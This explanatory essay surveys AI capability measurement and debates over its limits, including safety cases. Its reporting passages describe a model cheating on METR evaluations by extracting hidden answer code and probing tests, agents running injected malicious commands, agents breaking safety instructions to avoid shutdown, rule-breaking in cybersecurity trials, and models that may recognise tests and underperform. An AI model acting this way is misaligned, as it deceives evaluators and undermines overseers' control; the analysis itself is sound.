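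Horizons grew quickly in 2026. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January, when Opus 4.5 led with a 50% horizon of about five hours, she expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a larger set of tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is near the top of the range Cotra gave in January, but the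 comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that METR's earlier task set had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long a person would need for them. The new set has more long tasks, but the times people need for them are still partly estimated.

Cheating can also distort the result. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its usual harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests. The model's time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as successes, failures or neither.

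A one-week horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, and the agent may spend only a few hours on it. The people METR times are skilled but usually new to the code they work on. In 2025, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in one of its own code repositories as the people who maintained it.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Figures from real work look much less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

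Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for running models in production. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Work that looked finished sometimes needed substantial human correction.

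Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate the length of task AI can handle, because automatically scored tests favour tidy tasks and real work is messy. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

The 50% horizon is much shorter on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's. A rough extrapolation from OpenAI's success rates puts it at a little over two hours in October, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. But OpenAI's time estimates are probably for researchers who know the company's systems. If newcomers would need 5 to 18 times as long, those two hours would become 10 to 36, which would account for most of the difference. The same extrapolation gives a horizon of about 50 minutes on OpenAI's tasks in March, so it doubled roughly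 every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the trends are similar.

Naam's argument still holds for someone deciding what to delegate, because a manager knows how long a job takes the current staff, not how long it would take a skilled outsider. In October, agents failed more than half of the tasks that take existing staff two to four hours.

### Tests of whole jobs

On benchmarks that require a finished piece of professional work, scores depend heavily on whether partly correct work counts. Suppose a job has ten parts and an agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right. With partial credit, it scores 90% on average. If the work is usable only when every part is right, and the errors are independent, it scores about 35%.

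Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Freelancers had completed all the projects, taking about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compared the agents' work with the freelancers' and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it, with no partial credit in the main score. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That result is more than a year old, so it is useful as a baseline for measuring progress but not as an estimate of what current agents can do.

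The research firm SemiAnalysis announced a more recent test, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and software engineering, and agents have up to eight hours per task. In the finance tasks, an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* gives the leading results.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost per task |
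|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 9% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.5% | not given |

Every model scored zero in law, and only Carbon scored above zero in finance. At these rates, a successful task cost about $430 with Opus 5.5 and $150 with Carbon, not counting the cost of checking which tasks had succeeded.

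Part of the shortfall doesn't reflect ability. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra moves into first place when the three affected fields are left out. The task writers may also have influenced the result, because they were 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and gain from showing what models still can't do. Even so, scores this low on tasks with an eight-hour limit are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of a one-week horizon. In a separate part of the test, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

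The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) reports that models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them in July on job tasks from more than 50 industries. The score could mean the models finished less than a quarter of the tasks or did less than a quarter of the work on each, so it may not be comparable with the 12% on GDPx. The Berkeley test may be the same as Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that OpenAI used to promote GPT-6.2 in November, but the name alone isn't enough to confirm this.

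### Open-ended research

Most of these jobs come with a clear request, but part of the work in research is deciding what to do and judging whether the result is worth anything.

METR's November tests included tasks that call for this kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had already combined tasks that need judgement with tasks that are easy to verify. One task, based on a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, can be scored by timing the training. Another asked the model to rate conceptual arguments,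 which can only be checked against human judgement.

### Why work that is hard to check lags

The usual explanation for this difference is training. In reinforcement learning, a program can score millions of attempts at writing code, but nobody can do that for a research direction. It may take a year to find out whether it was good, and by then luck and other people's decisions will also have affected the outcome.

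Checks also help while an agent is working. An agent with a test to run can discard a bad attempt and try again, which is how models can solve research-level mathematics despite making many mistakes. But an agent that has designed a useless evaluation gets no error message, so it has to recognise the problem itself, which takes the same judgement it lacked when designing the evaluation.

When a task has no automatic check, developers can use a person or another model as a grader, but the model being trained then learns to satisfy the grader. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's impression of a model that was less than two weeks old. Automatic tests can also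 reward the wrong thing, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows.

Checkability doesn't fully explain which tasks AI does well. OpenAI's agents succeeded more than twice as often at monitoring a training run as at launching one, though both tasks have fairly clear outcomes. In GDPx, models scored zero in law, but they also nearly always scored zero in finance, where many answers are numbers that someone can verify. Missing background knowledge is a plausible cause in such cases, since an employee knows which spreadsheet is out of date and whom to ask.

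Persuasion is an exception in the other direction, because models moved opinion further than elite debaters did even though no program can verify that an argument is persuasive. One reason may be that human feedback rewards text that people find convincing, so models already get plenty of practice in ordinary training. Raters can immediately tell which of two answers is more convincing, but not which of two research plans will work.

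## Whether the limits are permanent

Models that fail at judging research plans may get better with the next training method, or they may lack something that no training can supply. People who argue about this often run together four claims:

- No machine can match human cognition.
- No system that gets its abilities by learning from data can.
- No LLM can, however large.
- No present LLM does.

Each claim implies the ones below it, but evidence for a lower claim gives little support to those above. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), cites Apple's Tower of Hanoi study as a challenge to the idea that designs like GPT-4's already contain the beginnings of general intelligence. But the study tested a few reasoning models from early 2025, so it is much better evidence about those models than about what such designs could ever do.

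Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that the limits are permanent for all machines. In their view, human intelligence comes from complex systems whose behaviour no model we can build will capture. People also live in a non-ergodic environment, they argue, which roughly means that even a very long record of the past is not a reliable sample of the future. They also reject rising benchmark scores as evidence against their claim, because of contamination, badly built tests and developers who optimise for the score.

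Landgrebe and Smith require more than a machine needs. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess without an accurate model of his brain. People also cope with an open-ended world by making rough guesses with a finite brain, so Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no machine can guess as well. Their complaints about benchmarks are often fair, but these only weaken the case that machines have already caught up.

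### Whether learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore have it in principle. They argue mathematically that nobody can build such a machine in practice by having it learn from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw error-free samples of what people do in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, including ones not yet invented. Ingenia has to find a program of limited size whose chance of choosing a human-like behaviour is at least

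(number of human-like behaviours / number of possible behaviours) + ε

where ε is a small margin. If a person might plausibly give 10 out of 1,000 possible replies, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia only has to beat 1% slightly. The margin can even shrink as situations take longer to describe, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of the length. The argument then runs:

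1. Building human-like AI by learning means finding such a program from samples of human behaviour.
2. A method that could do this efficiently could also efficiently solve a problem known as Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so if a widely believed conjecture is true, no efficient method can solve it.

It follows that no efficient method can build human-like AI by learning.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver gets sample inputs, each with an answer of 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the solver has to say which. A solver with a good enough learning method could tell by running it on the samples and checking whether the resulting program beats a coin flip on new ones. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a huge family of puzzles and scheduling problems that nobody knows how to solve in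 a practical amount of time as they grow.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it. They call such systems "at best decoys".

The second premise is the problem. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the proof needs a method that works on any data a computer could efficiently generate. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn well from human behaviour and still be useless on the arbitrary data in Perfect-vs-Chance.

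Guerzhoy exposes the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs". Every step still works, so learning to label those photographs should also be intractable, yet Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network learned to do it in 2012. A defender could reply that NP-hardness concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, and that ImageNet is one problem of a fixed size. That reply fails against Guerzhoy's simpler example, because the same proof would rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is easy at any size.

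One possible repair is to say that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could learn the rule from examples. But people need pen and paper for most algorithms, and the rule is easier to learn when the intermediate steps are visible. Guerzhoy also notes that learning methods have inductive biases, built-in leanings towards some patterns over others. A convolutional network's bias suits photographs, and some other bias might suit human behaviour.

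Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof. It leaves only a theorem about learning in general, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple functions can't be learned efficiently from examples. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, so human behaviour may still contain parts that no practical method can learn.

### LeCun's case against text prediction

Yann LeCun has no quarrel with learning. He helped to invent convolutional networks, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds world models. His target is the LLM, and his argument in 2026 is much the one he has developed since 2022:

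1. Human-level intelligence requires predicting what one's actions will do in the physical world, and planning with those predictions.
2. Most of the knowledge this takes is not in text.
3. Predicting tokens is a poor way to get it from video, because most of the detail in a video is unpredictable.
4. An LLM produces one token after another and does not plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

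LLMs will therefore not reach human-level intelligence, however large they get.

The third premise is the least obvious. Suppose a video shows a car approaching a fork on a windy day. A person can predict that the car will go left or right, but nobody can predict how each leaf will move. A network trained to predict the whole picture uses much of its capacity on the leaves. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the video into a shorter numerical description and predicts the description of the hidden or future part. Because JEPA doesn't have to reconstruct the picture, its description can omit details such as the movement of each leaf.

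This has worked to some extent. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it controlled robot arms that picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts. That is a good result for so little robot data, but it doesn't show that token prediction couldn't do the same. RT-2, which produced its movements as tokens, also improved on its predecessor.

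LeCun's second premise has led to at least one wrong prediction. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes that down. Within about a year, chatbots were answering the question correctly. His remark had put the example into text by then, but the models also answered correctly for other objects and surfaces.

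The fourth premise was more plausible before reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote code that modelled how the patrols moved in the maze game tu93. LeCun can answer that a grid of coloured cells with discrete turns suits a language model far better than a kitchen does. He can also say that a model with a camera, a code interpreter and reinforcement learning is no longer just a text predictor, but then his argument applies only to a kind of system that the leading companies have stopped building.

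The argument is most convincing for physical skills, where robots remain weak and little can be learned from text. It is much less convincing for mathematics and programming, where models trained first on text already do research-level work. Whether it rules out human-level intelligence depends on whether the definition includes physical skills such as loading a dishwasher.

### What AI researchers think

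Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The association published the survey in March 2025 with a report by a panel of 24 researchers (AAAI, 2025).

The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. The 76% may not refer to all of them, because people could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the questions on AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% figure reflects the opinions of about 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in AGI to answer.

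The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models in its title, but respondents were judging all current approaches. The survey question was also vague. Someone who expects AGI from an LLM plus one new idea for memory could answer "very unlikely", and so could someone who thinks AGI is a century away. Respondents might also have disagreed about whether reasoning models, then about six months old, counted as a current approach.

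The same survey asked what share of the techniques used would have to be symbolic for AI to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority thought neural networks alone would not be enough. That opinion looks doubtful for mathematics, because LLMs did well on Olympiad problems a few months later without a proof checker. It seems more plausible if running code counts as symbolic AI.

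Few of these experts seem to have believed that machines can never do it. The panel's chapter on embodied AI finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building agents with human-level performance. In 2023, AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, which asked nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. By ITU's account, they gave a 25% chance by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047, and a 2025 review of expert forecasts reached similar dates. Someone can doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect researchers to find what is missing within 20 years.

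Such dates are uncertain, though. A year earlier, the same survey had put the 50% date at 2060. An average that moves 13 years in a single year reflects current opinion more than how hard the problem is.

### The record of predicted limits

Many people reason that AI has overcome past limits, so it will overcome the present ones too. In January 2018 Gary Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning "thus far". His list is a fair test of this reasoning because he wrote it before LLMs became capable. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 on five things he predicted AI would still not be able to do in 2029. The table below includes four limits from the first list, two predictions from the second, and LeCun's example about a physical table.

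| Date | Limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Marcus) | No natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Overtaken in practice: an LLM solved SCAN in 2022, and another beat people on nested sentences in 2024 |
| 2018 (Marcus) | Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Partly overtaken: agents work out the rules of new games by acting, but a network can still predict orbits without the law behind them |
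| 2018 (Marcus) | Needs too much data | Standing: LLMs still train on far more words than any child hears |
| 2018 (Marcus) | Answers often can't be fully trusted | Standing: in April 2026, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to most of the questions it couldn't get right |
| January 2022 (LeCun) | Text can't teach a model that an object moves with its table | Overtaken by 2023 |
| 2022 (Marcus) | Can't turn any written proof into a form a computer can check | Close to overtaken: many of OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts came with Lean proofs, though many others didn't |
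| 2022 (Marcus) | Can't work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Standing on the latest evidence: the best entry scored 26% on simulated housework in 2025 |

Marcus's record is better than his critics usually admit. The limits that models have overcome mostly concern what they can do at their best, while the remaining limits concern how much training they need and how reliable they are.

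The pattern matters for the inductive argument because the remaining limits are not a random sample of those that people once named. Suppose people had named 20 limits, ten easy ones with a 50% chance of being overcome each year and ten hard ones with a 5% chance. In the first year, about 5.5 would be overcome, or 28%. After three years, about ten would remain, most of them hard, and only 11% of those would be overcome in the fourth year. Someone who extrapolated from the early years would greatly overestimate later progress.

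Optimists have a poor record too. Herbert Simon's ten-year forecast for chess was wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them in five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals were still training them in 2026.

Researchers also overcame the old limits in different ways. More data and larger networks were enough for some, while others needed reinforcement learning, image encoders or a harness that kept the model's reasoning between turns. The record is therefore good evidence against the claim that no machine can do something merely because none has done it yet, but it gives less support to the view that bigger LLMs alone will be enough.

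### Moving the goalposts

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it. A well-known version, attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, critics objected that it had only searched by brute force. Anyone who does this consistently will never accept that a machine has matched human cognition.

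It can be reasonable to drop a test of general intelligence after a machine passes it. Many people once thought that world-class chess required general intelligence, and Deep Blue, which could do nothing else, showed that it doesn't. It is fair to conclude that chess was a bad test of general intelligence, but not that Deep Blue couldn't really play chess.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model has an ability because it solved a benchmark meant to test it. *Future of AI*, a chapter of François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes LLM maintenance as a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers fix failing prompts one at a time and small changes to the same prompts still cause failures. One example is the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a contestant should switch doors after the host reveals a losing one. LLMs tended to give the standard answer even to altered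 versions in which it made no sense. Patching can't explain all of the progress, since models have since won private games that nobody could have patched in advance, but it makes old and famous test questions nearly worthless as evidence.

The Winograd schemas, a test of common sense that Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2012, show the risk of calling either an ability solved or a limit permanent too soon. A typical schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The machine has to say what is too big, and replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer. By 2019 a language model got 90% of the original problems right. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI then collected about 44,000 new ones, called WinoGrande, and filtered out those that gave the answer away through word associations. The best model scored 79% on these and people scored 94%, so it was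 too early to call the ability solved. Four years later GPT-4 scored 87.5%, closing more than half of a gap that sceptics could easily have thought permanent.

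## How surveys of AI capability frame the risks of autonomous systems

Expert panels that survey AI usually list its limits and then judge how dangerous it is, often on the basis of those limits. For example, a system that can't keep track of a plan for weeks presumably can't carry out an attack that takes weeks. This reasoning holds only while the limit remains, and some limits have disappeared within a year or two of being identified.

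### Permission and ability

A system is autonomous to the extent that it acts without a person approving each step. A person might approve every action in advance, have a few seconds to veto each one, read a log afterwards or never check at all. Autonomy is separate from ability. A robot vacuum cleaner works unsupervised but can do very little, while Deep Blue needed an operator to move its pieces even though it played chess better than anyone. An LLM that drafts emails for someone to send is no less able than one that sends them itself.

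Whoever deploys a model decides how much autonomy it has, and can change this without retraining it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 29 September, it added an appendix about "dots" to the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. OpenAI (2026) describes dots as always-on agents that run on Astra and use existing capabilities. The main change was therefore in how much Astra did unsupervised.

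More autonomy can cancel out the benefit of a better model. Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 payments a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong. If a clerk reviews them all and catches nine errors in ten, one wrong payment gets through every two days. A newer model gets only 0.1% wrong, so the company drops the review and gives it 20,000 payments a day. Then 20 wrong payments get through daily, 40 times as many as before, although the model's error rate is a fifth of what it was.

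Safety researchers also use "autonomy" to mean the ability to finish long pieces of work without help. A model can have this ability without permission to use it, and a sufficiently capable model may do things that nobody permitted.

### Harm through failure and harm through success

An autonomous system can cause harm by failing at a task people trust it to do. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. But the software kept reclassifying her and discarding her earlier path each time, so it didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car.

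Uber's software lacked an ability it needed, but a system can also do harm by succeeding at something unwanted. A criminal may ask an agent that is good at hacking to break into a bank's computers, or training may have rewarded a model for passing tests by any means, including cheating.

Two panels can therefore agree about what AI can't do and still disagree about how dangerous it is, because the same limit looks harmful in one framing and protective in the other. Poor long-term memory, for example, makes an agent more likely to forget a patient's allergy but less likely to keep up a fraud for months.

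Some cases fit both framings. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents would read. In up to 84% of attempts, the agents failed their users by successfully running the attackers' malicious commands.

### Early surveys

Stanford University runs the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes a report every five years. The first, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), considered how AI might change a typical North American city. Its panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own or was likely to do so soon.

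The panel's description was fair for the AI of 2016, and no catastrophe followed. But its reason, that AI lacked long-term goals, was weaker than its conclusion, because a system pursuing a short-term goal, such as passing a test, can also do serious damage.

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, reported to the Defense Department in January 2017. It saw no sign that recent successes were leading to AGI, and it wrote that most computer scientists considered talk of existential threats "at best uninformed". It was much more worried that deep networks would fail. It warned that they were immature in the "ilities", an engineering term for qualities such as reliability, maintainability and resistance to attack. A network has so many weights that nobody could explain exactly how it reached a result, and the usual methods of verifying software didn't apply. JASON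 considered this a serious obstacle to using such networks in weapons.

JASON's worry about verification has held up better than its dismissal of larger threats. Nine years later, the United Nations panel still says that checking whether an AI system works as intended is an open challenge.

The second AI100 report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), introduced a set of standing questions so that later panels could record what had changed. In ActuIA (2021), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield says the first report, in 2016, "only briefly addressed risks and challenges" and that concern had since grown considerably. The dangers the 2021 panel stressed came mostly from people relying on AI too much, as with biased decisions, or using it to mislead others, as with disinformation.

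### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published indicators that rate AI on nine abilities, each on a five-level scale where level 5 corresponds to full human ability. The OECD rated the systems of late 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and memory. It rated them at level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition, handling objects and robotic intelligence.

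The OECD designed the indicators mainly to help governments plan for changes in work and education. A ministry can compare the levels with a job's demands and estimate whether AI could soon do it. The indicators are much less useful for judging danger, because a single level for problem solving can't show that a model that struggles with everyday problems is also an expert at finding software flaws.

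The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts what still prevents AI from automating most mental work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarises a report that identifies eight limitations, and describes six of them:

- performance on tasks whose results are hard to check
- performance on tasks that take people a long time
- coping with messy surroundings, such as running a real vending machine at a profit
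- reliability, including knowing when an answer may be wrong
- learning on the job
- original insight

AISI treats each limitation as something to monitor and suggests signs that would show AI is overcoming it, such as a model winning an essay prize judged by humans, or methods that let models update their own weights moving from the laboratory into products. The list is closer to a set of barriers between today's systems and far more powerful ones than to a reassurance that AI is safe.

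Most of the experts believed that scaling up LLMs would be enough to remove the barriers, though AISI warns that they don't represent the full range of opinion. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would be enough. AISI's choice of experts is reasonable for a safety body, which needs to know what to watch for if those who expect fast progress are right. But some of its evidence quickly became outdated. AISI extrapolated METR's older trend to month-long software tasks by 2030, while METR's November 2026 figures would put them in 2027.

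AISI also points out that a false answer doesn't always mean the model couldn't have answered correctly. The model may have learned to bluff, or it may be deceiving the user. The false answer looks the same whether it is an honest mistake or deception.

The International AI Safety Report, first published by the UK government department DSIT (2024), covers both reliability and loss of control. The 2026 edition, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, has a separate chapter on each. Loss of control means that AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report warns that ordinary failures are more dangerous in agents because people have less chance to step in. It judges that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

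The same report says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. This weakens the report's reassurance about loss of control. Assessors should also be less confident that a model lacks an ability if tests can miss it.

The United Nations panel, which has 40 members, issued its preliminary report in July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). In the preliminary report, the panel lists limits much like those AISI lists: unreliability, factual errors, trouble with the physical world and with long projects, and weaker performance in many languages. But it doesn't treat any of these limits as protection against the risks of autonomous systems. It stresses that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that in laboratory experiments some have broken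 safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

Such experiments are good evidence of what a model can do, but they usually put it in a contrived situation, so they are poor evidence of how often it will do it. The lack of a guarantee is also a weak objection, since nobody can guarantee that human employees will follow instructions either. The panel's complaint about oversight is stronger, because companies can check an employee's references and sue for damages but have no reliable way to detect a model that hides what it can do.

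The third AI100 report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, was published on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes it as a 127-page document from a panel led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026) lists 12 main conclusions, including that risks once regarded as pure science fiction are now emerging, while existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. This differs sharply from 2016, when the first panel contrasted its findings with fantastic predictions in the press.

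Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) also considers why AI insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. In the first framing, underestimating AI mostly leads people to worry too much about failures, while in the second it leads them to worry too little.

The report also cites an experiment on how people use autonomous systems, published in *Nature* in 2025. According to Infobae, participants could hand a task to an AI with only a general goal, such as making more money, and the share who behaved honestly fell from 95% to as low as 12%. An autonomous system can let people benefit from cheating without asking for it outright.

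### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a developer could put in one. The simplest is that the model is unable to do the harm:

1. Causing a certain harm requires ability A.
2. If the model had A, the developer's tests would reveal it.
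3. The tests did not reveal A, so the model lacks it.
4. The model therefore can't cause the harm, and the risk is acceptable.

The great advantage of this argument is that it doesn't require knowing how the model would behave. If the model can't break into a power company's network, its other behaviour doesn't affect that risk.

A person who can break into well-defended computers usually also has patience, a good memory and sound judgement, but AI abilities are so uneven that an assessor cannot safely assume a model needs them too. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) contrasts a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad with reading analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. The United Nations panel reports that a model soon found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, which nobody could have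 predicted from the clock result.

An autonomous system may not need to be reliable to cause harm. An attack that works on only 2% of targets has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. Unreliability protects people better when a failed attempt uses substantial resources or exposes the attacker.

Benchmark errors are dangerous when they make a model look less capable than it is, because they can give false reassurance. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so it can cause a false alarm but not false reassurance. Testers may underestimate a model if they use a poor harness, allow too little time for reasoning, or include faulty questions that count correct answers as wrong. Stanford HAI (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, ranging from 2% of questions in MMLU Math to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school maths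 problems.

The United Nations panel warns that models which recognise a test could deliberately underperform on questions about dangerous abilities, whether or not someone instructed them to. It adds that developers design most of the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mainly get the results developers choose to share.

The quality of the tests makes a large difference to what a clean result is worth. Suppose assessors start with a 20% suspicion that a model has ability A, and their tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would detect A 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 1%:

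(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 0.012

If they would detect it only 40% of the time, the suspicion falls only to 13%. That may be acceptable when the risk is rude emails but not when it is power cuts, so the argument always ends with a judgement about how much risk to accept.

A model that lacks a capability now may gain it later if someone gives it better tools or a better harness. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show how much that can matter. Anyone can also continue training an open-weight model, and the developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded. An inability argument for such a model therefore has to cover everything anybody might do to it later.

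Arguments about an AI system's risks need to be remade for each new version. On CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce 1,507 known software flaws, the United Nations panel reports a best score of 83.1% for preview models in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier. A developer that relied on the earlier score would, within 12 months, have badly underestimated what agents could do.

Developers can strengthen the argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability by testing it with the best available tools, giving it extra training on the dangerous task and setting the warning threshold well below the dangerous level. These steps don't help with harm caused by a system failing at its task. Uber's self-driving car was dangerous because it lacked an ability it needed, so no test for dangerous abilities would have caught the problem.

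### From "cannot" to "threshold reached"

Developers' early safety assessments relied heavily on evidence that models were unable to do dangerous things. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that preliminary tests found the model ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's cybersecurity risk as low. Given ten attempts at each hacking challenge, the model solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level.

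By 2025 some conclusions had become more cautious. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making biological or chemical weapons. Moving from "cannot" to "cannot rule out" means that a developer adds safeguards unless tests give good evidence that the ability is absent, instead of waiting until tests reveal it.

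OpenAI's Preparedness Framework now has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which trigger stricter safeguards. Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and develop working ways to exploit them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Both conditions describe autonomy as an ability, regardless of what the model is permitted to do.

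| Date | Model | OpenAI's rating for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cannot rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |

The August conclusion relied on expert assessments as well as test results (OpenAI). Less than four weeks later, Astra became the first model the company placed at the Critical level.

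OpenAI released Astra anyway, so it could no longer argue that the model was unable to do harm. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists some of the new restrictions, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of how it uses tools. Clymer and colleagues would call this a control argument, meaning that the model could do the harm but safeguards will prevent it. OpenAI also says in its safety overview that Astra itself handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including when it acts as an agent.

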